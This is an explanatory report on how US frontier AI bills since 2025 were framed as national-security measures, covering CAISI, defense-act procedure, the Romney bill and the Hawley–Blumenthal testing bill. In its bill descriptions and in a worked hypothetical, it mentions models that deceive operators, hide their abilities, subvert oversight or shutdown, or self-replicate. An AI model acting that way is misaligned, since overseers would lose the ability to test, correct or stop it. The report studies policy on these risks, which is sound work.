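# National-security framing of frontier AI bills in the US Congress since 2025

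## What counts as a frontier AI bill, and how does one become law?

Since 2025, members of the US Congress have introduced bills on the most advanced artificial intelligence, many of which they have defended on national-security grounds. Some would have the government test AI models for dangerous abilities. Others would protect AI companies from foreign spies, or track the chips used to train the models and keep them from China. National-security framing means presenting a measure as protection against foreign adversaries, weapons or attacks on the state. Sponsors could often defend the same measure as consumer protection or AI safety. The choice of framing can affect which committee gets a bill, who supports it, and whether Congress can include it in the annual defense authorization act.

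### Frontier models, compute thresholds and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier AI bill deals with such models or with what it takes to build them, chiefly advanced chips. US law defines artificial intelligence more broadly. The definition, which Giella (2026) quotes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, from spam filters to the newest chatbots. Bills on deepfakes, facial recognition or software that screens job applicants are therefore AI bills, but not frontier AI bills.

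What counts as frontier "of its time" changes as models improve, and drafters usually want a fixed standard. Many of them use a compute threshold, which applies a rule to any model whose training takes more than a set number of operations (single additions or multiplications). The usual figure is 10^26 operations, which President Biden used in an October 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take a little over 3,000 years to reach that figure, and 10,000 such chips running at full speed would take about four months.

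A computation threshold is practical because a developer knows before a training run starts roughly how much computation it will use, and nobody has to agree in advance on what makes a model dangerous. But computation is only a proxy for ability. As training methods improve, a later model can match an earlier one with less computation and fall below the threshold, while cheaper chips let more developers exceed it.

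Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Whoever copies them has the model, without paying for the training.

Three dangers recur in the bills. A model might give an unskilled person real help in making a biological or chemical weapon or in attacking computer systems. A foreign state might steal the weights of an American company's best model. And an AI system might act against its developer's instructions in a way the developer cannot stop, which is called "loss of control." Several bills use the term "catastrophic risk" for the worst outcomes, mass casualties or very large damage, though each defines it in its own way.

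### CAISI, the government's testing center

The most important federal body for these bills is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on June 3, 2025.

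CAISI dropped "Safety" from its name but still works on national security. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The statement also put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also compares American systems with those of adversaries and looks for backdoors in foreign ones. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

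CAISI does all of this testing under voluntary agreements with developers, and it cannot order a company to hand over a model or hold back a release. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one test, DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the center. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and it is meant to measure "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, with the best scoring about 67%. In most cases, the models answered even when they had recognized a question as potentially dual-use. Methods for evaluating uplift are still being developed, and NIST is taking public comments on a draft guide until February 22, 2027.

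At the end of September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents. By October 12 the center had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The task list on NIST's page for the center is nearly the 2025 list with "SI" in place of "AI". Trump's order does not apply to statutes or bills, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has said that Congress will not adopt the term for AI in general. Bills written before the change still call the center CAISI. One of them, which the House Science Committee approved in June 2026, would put the center into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

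The center also has a small budget and unstable leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of November 8, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center lost two directors in 2026, one of them within days of his hiring, and stopped publishing its findings on how safely certain AI systems performed. Its officials have begun to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. None of this needed a vote in Congress, which is a large part of the case for writing the center into statute.

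### From introduction to signature

A bill starts when a member of the House or Senate introduces it. Any member can introduce a bill on any subject, so introduction is weak evidence that a bill will pass. If a bill has not become law when the two-year Congress ends, it lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. The 119th Congress opened in January 2025 and ends on January 3, 2027.

The chamber then refers the bill to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. A House bill about NIST goes to the Science Committee. Bills about chip exports go to Foreign Affairs in the House and Banking in the Senate. Frontier AI involves many subjects, and a bill that covers several can go to several committees, at once or in sequence. Any of them can hold it up.

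If the committee's chair takes an interest, the committee may hold hearings and then a markup, where members debate amendments and vote on whether to advance the bill. The chair has considerable control over this stage. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives a small example from a markup on June 25, 2026. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had planned to offer an amendment on how data centers affect nearby communities. She told the committee that the majority had threatened to pull the whole bill if she did, and she did not offer it. Chairman Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, replied that offering an amendment never guarantees that the committee will consider or adopt it.

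Most bills never reach a markup. Members file thousands of bills in each Congress, committees have time for only a small share, and a chair can block a bill by leaving it off the calendar. House members can pull a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, but that takes signatures from a majority of the whole House and seldom works.

A bill that gets through committee needs time on the floor. In the House, a simple majority can normally set the terms of debate and pass it. In the Senate, ending debate on a contested bill usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, so the majority party usually needs votes from the other party. The second chamber then has to pass exactly the same text, which often means another committee and more delay. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

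### Why the defense act carries other bills

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) goes through the same formal steps but is far more likely to become law. It sets defense policy and authorizes programs, while separate appropriations bills provide the money. The fiscal year (FY) 2025 act was the 64th in as many years, according to a *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Congress enacted the FY2026 act too. A second Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2025), on navigating the act, cites this regularity as part of the reason members use the NDAA to carry legislation from other committees.

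Outside material can enter a bill at several points. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each write their own bill. A chair can include a provision in the draft that the committee marks up, and members can add more by amendment. According to Thornberry (2021), the House markup usually runs 12 to 20 hours and tends to end in a lopsided vote in favor. The Senate committee mostly works behind closed doors. On the House floor, members have sometimes been able to offer hundreds of amendments, many of which pass in batches without separate votes. Leaders can also combine agreed changes into one package, called a manager's amendment.

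In the House, a member who offers a committee amendment on another committee's subject typically has to bring a letter in which that committee's chair waives the right to have the bill referred there. The rule also covers the Armed Services chair's own draft of the defense bill. Without the letters, the bill could be referred to other committees and delayed by weeks. The chair of Energy and Commerce, for example, can therefore keep an AI provision out of the House committee's bill by declining to sign.

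The two chambers must then agree on one text. Traditionally, a conference committee does this, with members drawn mainly from the two Armed Services Committees and sometimes from other committees for their parts of the bill. Leaders can also trade amendments without a formal conference. The FY2025 act passed that way. Its final text was a House amendment to a Senate amendment to a different bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025). Either way, much depends on the chairs and senior minority members of the Armed Services Committees, who in 2026 were Senators Roger Wicker and Jack Reed and Representatives Mike Rogers and Adam Smith.

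Members of Congress cannot amend a conference report on the floor, so a senator who objects to one AI section must accept it or vote against the entire defense act. This makes inclusion in the final text very valuable. Negotiators also remove provisions. Trump and leading Republicans wanted the FY2026 act to preempt state AI laws, or displace them with federal law, but MeriTalk reported that the compromise text omitted the provision after strong resistance from both parties.

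Congress has passed AI legislation as part of a defense act before. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* lists the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which supplied the broad statutory definition of AI, as division E of Public Law 116-283, the FY2021 defense act.

The Intelligence Authorization Act is the yearly law for the intelligence agencies. The House and Senate intelligence committees write it, and Congress often passes it as part of the NDAA. A sponsor can therefore get a bill into the defense act by adding it to the intelligence act, and can do most of the persuading in a small committee that works largely in secret and already thinks about foreign spies.

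Congress passes the National Defense Authorization Act every year out of habit, though, and the FY2027 cycle has strained that habit. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in July 2026 over the war in Iran. On July 22 the House passed its version by 216 to 212, a much narrower margin than usual, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voter-ID measure before the bill went to the Senate. On October 6 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still sending its views to the Armed Services leaders, in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

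### Outcomes, and who bears the duty

Five terms describe how far a bill has got:

- Stalled: the bill is sitting in committee without a vote.
- Advanced in committee: a committee has marked it up and voted to send it on. The House Science Committee did this on June 25, 2026, by 29 to 0, with a bill to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data for researchers.
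- Passed one chamber: the House or the Senate has approved it and the other has not, as with the House's FY2027 defense bill in July 2026.
- Absorbed: its substance became law, or moved forward, inside a larger bill. Language from the U.S.-Taiwan Defense Innovation Partnership Act went into the FY2026 defense act in this way, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025).
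- Enacted: the bill became law under its own number.

Congress's records may still list a bill as "referred to committee" after its language has become law as part of another bill. Negotiators also often trim the language they take in, so a sponsor may announce that a bill is "in the NDAA" when the NDAA only calls for a study where the original bill had a mandate. Finding out how much of a bill was adopted requires comparing the two texts.

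Provisions also differ in whom they bind. Some impose duties on government agencies. The FY2026 defense act, for example, orders the defense secretary to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. An agency that ignores such an order risks an angry hearing or a smaller budget. Presidents can impose similar duties without Congress by executive order, though a later president can revoke the order. Trump imposed such duties in a June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which refers to "new national security considerations".

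Other duties fall on companies, which can face fines, lawsuits or the loss of a license for breaking them. The GAIN AI Act, for example, which was left out of the FY2026 defense act, would have required American chipmakers to offer their products to US buyers before selling abroad.

Procurement rules are an intermediate case. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a section that directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI systems it buys. That section binds the Pentagon and affects developers only if they choose to sell to it.

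The distinction also affects a bill's chances. The Armed Services Committees can give the Pentagon a new task largely on their own authority. A rule for every frontier developer in the country also falls under the committees that oversee commerce, so more chairs must agree to waive jurisdiction, and the companies have a reason to lobby each of them.

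## Why did sponsors begin to put frontier risk in security terms?

In 2023 and 2024, the federal government usually discussed the risks of advanced AI in terms of "safety". President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 was about "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI, and his administration named its new testing body the AI Safety Institute. A few members of Congress were already arguing for frontier rules on national-security grounds, and they introduced a bill before Donald Trump returned to office. In 2025 the Trump administration turned against the word "safety", and the security argument became the one Republicans were most likely to consider. Part of this account is inference, because sponsors have said almost nothing about why they chose to argue in security terms, though they have said a good deal about why AI threatens national security.

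### Bills that died with the last Congress

The Future of AI Innovation Act, which senators introduced in April 2024, would have put the AI Safety Institute into law. The bill is now defunct, according to *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), its entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a House bill with a similar aim, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have set up a center to evaluate the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The House Science Committee approved it on September 11, 2024, and the committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its endorsers.

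After the November election, supporters tried to make the institute permanent before Trump took office. The defense act was one possible route, and NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported that Obernolte called himself "very optimistic". The attempt failed. A few Senate Republicans opposed the AI measures that colleagues wanted to add to must-pass bills, including Ted Cruz of Texas, the incoming chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. According to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024), Cruz saw bills like the Future of AI Innovation Act as an extension of Biden's approach to regulation, despite their industry and bipartisan support.

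House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had also been working on an AI package for the end of the session, but Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported that they never reached a deal. Congress did pass AI provisions in the FY2025 defense act. The law firm Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) called them the first, and probably the only, AI provisions of that Congress. They required defense agencies to start pilot programs and did little to regulate anyone.

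Support from companies and both parties had therefore not been enough. Cruz objected to where the safety bills came from, so a sponsor who wanted to try again had reason to find an argument that Republicans did not associate with Biden.

### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King had already made one such argument in the spring of 2024, when they published a framework for federal oversight of frontier models that was limited to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. On December 19, 2024, they and Senator Maggie Hassan turned it into a bill. Only fifteen days of that Congress remained and Romney was retiring, so the bill had no chance of passing. Romney called it a starting point for Congress "and the incoming administration". The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *Preserving American Dominance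 in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, 2024).

A model had to meet three conditions to come under the bill:

- Its training took more than 10^26 operations.
- It was either broadly capable and general-purpose, or designed for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber operations.
- People in the United States could use it.

Because a fixed number goes out of date, the commerce secretary would have had to recommend any needed changes to this definition at least every two years, based on what models could do.

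The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national-security experience. Eight other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the nuclear weapons agency, would each have lent it at least one employee. The office would have had a year to design a test that developers would run on their own models before release. The test would have compared each model with a "baseline risk", meaning how well a person could create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without a frontier model. This is the same idea as the "uplift" that CAISI now tries to measure.

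The developer would have sent in its results with a notice that it wanted to release the model. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days and prohibited the release if it found that the developer had not done enough to reduce those risks. A developer that lost could have asked for a second review or appealed to the commerce secretary. Models that the office had not prohibited would not have needed a general license. The sponsors compared the process to that of CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. They also promised "a presumption of approval", according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

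The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024) would have set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model and fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking other rules. Developers would also have had to follow federal cybersecurity standards to protect their model weights. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have had to check the identity of foreign customers. Owners of data centers capable of 10^20 operations a second would have had to report the centers' locations. A data center running at that speed would pass the 10^26 threshold in under twelve days.

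The sponsors specified that the office "may not require" evaluations for any risk outside the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber categories. It therefore could not have made a developer test whether a model deceives its operators or resists shutdown, unless the behavior bore on one of those categories. The only provision for other dangers was a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks" every two years.

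The senators' public statements narrowed too. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Jack Reed's office in the spring, Romney warned of risks to "national security and our humanity at large". His December statement repeats much of the earlier one but mentions only risks to "national security". Reed spoke in the spring of AI's "security threats and ethical issues", and in December of adversaries who might use AI to threaten "American security and leadership". Trump won the election between the two sets of statements. Neither senator explained the changes, so linking them to the election is a guess, though a reasonable one.

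### The Department of Energy AI Act

In July 2024, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to give the Energy Department $2.4 billion a year for five years, mostly to build AI. The money would have paid for computing systems, at least eight research centers at the national laboratories and at least 500 new researchers. The security justification was that the department's laboratories already maintain the nuclear stockpile and hold secret weapons data.

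The program included a smaller program on risk, which the department was to run in consultation with the defense and intelligence agencies. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) lists the dangerous abilities it had to study. Most concern what people could do with AI, such as create malware or nuclear, chemical and biological threats. The last two concern the AI system's own ability to deceive a human operator or work against the operator's goals, and its ability to act autonomously "in ways that conflict with human intentions". Manchin and Murkowski thus treated loss of control as a subject for the national-security agencies. The security argument did not require Romney to choose the narrower list in his bill.

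Romney's bill put duties on companies, backed by fines and prison, while the energy bill put its risk duties on a government department. This may explain the difference in scope, although no sponsor gave that reason. A company that faces a ban needs a test with a definite pass mark, and it is easier to set one for help with a weapon than for deception.

A second bill with nearly the same name followed in September 2024. It cut the funding to $300 million a year and kept the order to classify the risks, but in AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), that order lists no particular dangers. Both energy bills lapsed with the rest.

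### "Safety" loses its standing

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, as one of many revocations in Executive Order 14148, according to Counsel Stack. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Officials had to review agency actions taken under Biden's order and suspend or rescind any that conflicted with this policy. The new order also called for an action plan within 180 days and made the national security adviser one of the three officials responsible for it. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) called Biden's order "dangerous" and its requirements for companies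 unnecessarily burdensome.

Vice President JD Vance told foreign governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11 that his subject was "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, the theme of an earlier summit, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He also said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", a line that The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* put at the head of its transcript. In the same speech he listed national security among the fields that AI would transform.

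Employees of the AI Safety Institute were not invited to Paris, and the week after the speech Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the institute was among the targets of planned mass firings of recently hired federal staff. It was not yet clear whether officials objected to the institute's work or its new staff were simply the easiest to dismiss. A former senior Commerce Department employee told Axios that being "allergic" to the word "safety" would leave the government knowing less about the most powerful models. In March, NIST told its partner scientists to drop "AI safety" from the skills it expected of members, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. Lutnick renamed the institute in June. MLex's *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role* judged that the work had hardly changed and attributed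 the new name to Republicans' "aversion to the word 'safety'".

Obernolte also changed his proposed name for the institute. In early 2025 he planned to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. His bill that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 instead puts "Security" in the name, Roll Call reported. This is the clearest case of one sponsor replacing a neutral word with "security" for much the same institution, though Roll Call does not give his reason.

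### Competition with China

The race with China gave members of both parties a reason to care about frontier AI, but they used it to support different policies. As early as 2016, Cruz said that falling behind could have "grave implications for national security". Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reported that Republicans cited China to support faster permits, more coal and lighter regulation. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, cited the race to attack Trump for letting less-advanced AI chips go to China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that the narrative was "used to unlock" other policies, which people should judge on their merits. Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that the phrase had become commonplace.

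Opponents of a testing requirement could object that tests would slow American companies down and help China. When Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced their bill for mandatory evaluations in September 2025, the White House was warning that regulation could hurt the United States in its competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*. Romney and his colleagues had anticipated this objection in their bill, which stated that the government should address extreme risks while letting American industry keep its advantage over foreign adversaries, and that new rules should not shut out new companies.

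Sponsors could even use the word "safety" again once it referred to China. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said in his office's *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (November 2025) that the country's "prosperity and safety" depended on winning the AI race.

### What the AI Action Plan gave sponsors

Trump's *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) came out on July 23, 2025. Much of it is about removing regulation, and it warns against smothering AI "in bureaucracy at this early stage". A sponsor of frontier legislation could still find several useful passages in it.

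The most useful part of America's AI Action Plan for sponsors is its section on national-security risks in frontier models. The plan says the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It puts CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier systems for those risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". It also explains how examining American models helps the government prepare for foreign threats. The United States is ahead, so the dangers in its models are probably "a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. After the plan came out in July 2025, members who wanted to fund CAISI or put it into law could point to a task that Trump's own administration had given it.

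On chips, the plan recommended that the Commerce Department and White House offices "explore" location verification features to ensure that advanced chips are not in "countries of concern". Sponsors had already introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks, that May, so the idea did not originate with the plan. But the plan made it harder to call the bill hostile to the administration's policy. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill in March 2026, its chairman, Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, said it was about "winning the AI arms race".

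A third passage kept part of the old safety agenda. It acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defense "where lives are at stake". It proposed a research program under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on how models work inside, how to control them and how to make them withstand attack. Safety researchers had wanted such work for years, but the passage justified it by the military's need for reliable systems.

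None of these passages called for Congress to put a duty on developers. The evaluations depend on partnership with companies, and "explore" is a weak verb. The administration later kept to this approach with a 2026 order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to ArcaMax. When House members released a broad AI bill days afterward, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of strict requirements on companies. The plan was therefore good support for a bill about CAISI but much weaker support for one like Romney's.

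CAISI carried out some of the testing. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit current to August 27, 2026, lists published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The audit found no public evidence of how agencies use the results.

### What sponsors said about their reasons

Sponsors who use the security argument usually present it as a description of the danger. Romney said in December 2024 that the country must protect AI "from terrorists and adversaries looking to cause widespread harm". FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reported that Hawley, a Missouri Republican, named "national security, civil liberties, and labor protections" together when he introduced his bill with Blumenthal. Blumenthal's statement in the same article was about infrastructure, labor markets and civil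 liberties. In a later interview in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" and emphasized national security, saying Congress needed to track those risks "because that's a big one".

None of these statements is about tactics. The idea that sponsors took up security language because "safety" no longer persuaded Republicans is an inference from the timing, the changed names and the edited quotations. It is probably right about some sponsors, and Obernolte's renamed center is the best evidence. It does not explain the Romney group's original framework, which came out while Biden was president and "safety" was still in favor. The group's bill also cited testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that advanced models could help create extreme national-security risks. These senators may have used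 security language because they believed weapons were the most serious danger.

Supporters outside Congress did not always use the same terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI rules, welcomed the Romney bill in MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. The announcement described the bill as a safeguard against both the misuse of frontier models and their "misalignment", in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The office's mandatory tests could hardly have covered misalignment.

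The policy writer Anton Leicht has warned advocates that if a "head of AI security" asks Congress for the same things as last year's "head of AI safety", members will notice and ask what the difference is, and the answer "cannot be 'security sounds great to Republicans'". To answer that question, Romney could have pointed to the clause that allowed his review office to require tests only for weapons and cyber risks.

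## Would the government have to test frontier models before release?

No federal law requires a developer to submit a frontier model for government testing before release, and CAISI tests only the models that companies agree to share. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025, would make testing compulsory. The Energy Department would run the tests, which would cover loss of control and other dangers that Romney's bill left out. S. 2938 is milder than Romney's bill in one respect, because the department could not forbid a release if a model did badly.

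### Which developers, and what they would hand over

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Romney's bill also considered a model's purpose, but this one does not, so a weather model trained with that much computation would be covered just as a chatbot would. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, which normally needs both chambers and the president's signature. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* treated this clause as the likely remedy for an outdated threshold, though requiring a new law for each change makes it slow.

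The duties apply to anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The bill does not define "substantially modifies", so a company that retrains another firm's open-weight model might be covered.

A covered developer would have to take part in the department's testing program and, on request, hand over whatever the program needs. That may include:

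- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- the model weights
- the interface engine or other software that runs it
- detailed information about its training and architecture

Under Romney's bill, by contrast, developers would have run the government's test themselves and sent in the results.

No one could deploy an advanced system without meeting these duties. "Deploy" means to release the system (including as open source), sell it or give anyone outside the company access to it. Violating the duties or the bar on deployment would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

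The bar has no start date, so it would apply from enactment, while the department would have 90 days to set up the program. Nothing exempts models already on sale. For up to 90 days, a company could therefore be required to take part in a program that did not yet exist. Presumably a developer that answered any requests would be in compliance, but the drafters did not settle this.

### What the department would test for

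The program would offer "standardized and classified testing" to gather data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Its testers would have to match or exceed real-world jailbreaking techniques, which get around a model's safeguards. They would include red teams as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors, who would attack each system to find its weaknesses. Where feasible, the department would also arrange outside assessments and blind evaluations. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks found.

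Some of the dangers appear in the bill's definition of an adverse incident, and others appear in the list of subjects that the department would have to analyze for Congress.

| Danger named in the bill | Kind of concern |
|---|---|
| Weaponization by a foreign adversary, a terrorist organization or another US adversary | Ordinary security |
| Threats to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure | Ordinary security |
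| Loss of control | AI safety |
| Scheming, such as hiding abilities from operators or trying to defeat a shutdown | AI safety |
| Self-replication, autonomous decision-making and automated AI development | AI safety |
| Superintelligence and existential threats to humanity | AI safety |
| Significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets | Civil rights and economic policy |

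An attempt at any of the incidents in the definition would count as an incident too.

Most of the list comes from the AI safety field. The drafters defined superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad goals, can match or exceed people at most tasks, and might be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. The definition also covers systems that could easily be modified to have all three traits. If such a system seemed likely to arise, the department would have to propose options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization".

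The definition of loss of control is much looser, and meeting any one of its seven criteria is enough. One is that a system "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". Another is that it behaves contrary to its instructions, which a chatbot does when it ignores a request to keep an answer short. If the definition is read literally, nearly every model tested would have an incident. The department would have to grade incidents by severity to learn much from the counts, and the bill does not require it to.

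The security language around these dangers is fairly light. The opening statement of S. 2938 lists national security first among five things at risk, followed by public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and labor markets. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), a release from Senator Hawley's office, described the program as tracking "AI safety concerns", nearly four months after the administration had dropped "Safety" from the name of its testing center. In the same release, Blumenthal complained that companies had rushed products to market that were "unsafe for the public". S. 2938 is therefore only partly a national-security bill, and its sponsors were open about its other aims.

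### Why the Energy Department?

The sponsors' statements announcing the bill do not explain why they chose this department, but the likely reasons are practical. It runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers and does national-security research, as Biometric Update noted. Its nuclear weapons laboratories have people with clearances who can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon. A civilian agency without secret weapons data would find that harder. Manchin and Murkowski had picked the same department in 2024.

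An energy agency is better suited to assessing some of the dangers than others. A weapons laboratory has no special knowledge of labor markets or civil liberties, which the program would also have to assess. Biometric Update expected both industry and civil-liberties advocates to question why an energy agency, rather than a new independent commission, should control what reaches the market.

### A model just over the line

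Suppose a company trains a chatbot on 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. Training reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations after about 116 days, and the company stops on day 127, at roughly 1.1 × 10^26. If it had stopped on day 110, it would have been under the threshold and would have had no obligations to the government.

The company now wants to sell access to the model.

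1. It is a covered developer, so it joins the Energy Department's program.
2. The department asks for the code, the training data and the weights, and the company supplies them.
3. Testers find that the model sometimes conceals its abilities from its operators. The department sends the company a report and recommends ways to contain the problem.
4. The company releases the model anyway. It has taken part and handed over what the department requested, so it has complied. It does not have to follow the recommendations, though the finding can go into the department's next report to Congress.

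If the company refuses to hand over the weights and sells access for 30 days, the minimum fine is $30 million, at $1 million a day. Refusing the request is a violation by itself, so if the company had already refused for 20 days before the release, the violation would have lasted 50 days and the minimum would be $50 million. The wording leaves open whether a court could also treat the refusal and the release as separate violations and fine the company for both on the days they overlap.

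Romney's bill allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for most violations. In S. 2938 the same figure is the minimum, and there is no maximum. The minimum seems unlikely to deter large companies, though Biometric Update judged it high enough to stop them from treating it as a cost of doing business. A full year of violation would cost $365 million, which a company earning billions from a model might pay. Much would depend on how far above the minimum a court would go. S. 2938 does not name an agency to bring the case, and it gives developers no procedure for contesting a request.

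### The plan for permanent oversight

Testing is also meant to prepare Congress to write a permanent law. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight of advanced AI. If the program took its full 90 days to start, the recommendation could draw on about nine months of testing.

The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures based on the test results. It would also have to outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically and continuously, and cover whether this work required a new office, a new agency or more money. For dangers that the tests showed were imminent, the secretary would have to set out clear options for government action. The department would update the plan at least once a year.

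The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The sunset clause doesn't cover the bar on deployment, which is tied to the program but would remain law after the program ended.

### Objections

The bill authorizes no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted a month after its introduction. Under the bill, the secretary's plan may suggest additional funding, but until then the department would have to pay for elite red teams and secure computing out of its existing budget.

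The bill does not require the department to publish any results, although Hawley's announcement promised "real transparency" and both sponsors said that the public would be better informed. The tests would be classified, the formal report on each model would go to its developer, and the plan would go to Congress. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing the prompts that got weapons advice out of a model would show others how to get it, but that does not explain why findings about labor markets should be secret. In September 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, defended a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would put the responsibility in the Commerce Department. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quoted her as saying that this would keep the work in public view "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

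Developers also worry about secrecy. They would be giving the government a copy of their model weights, their most valuable property, and every additional copy gives foreign spies another chance to steal them. The bill sets no rules for how the department must guard the weights or protect trade secrets.

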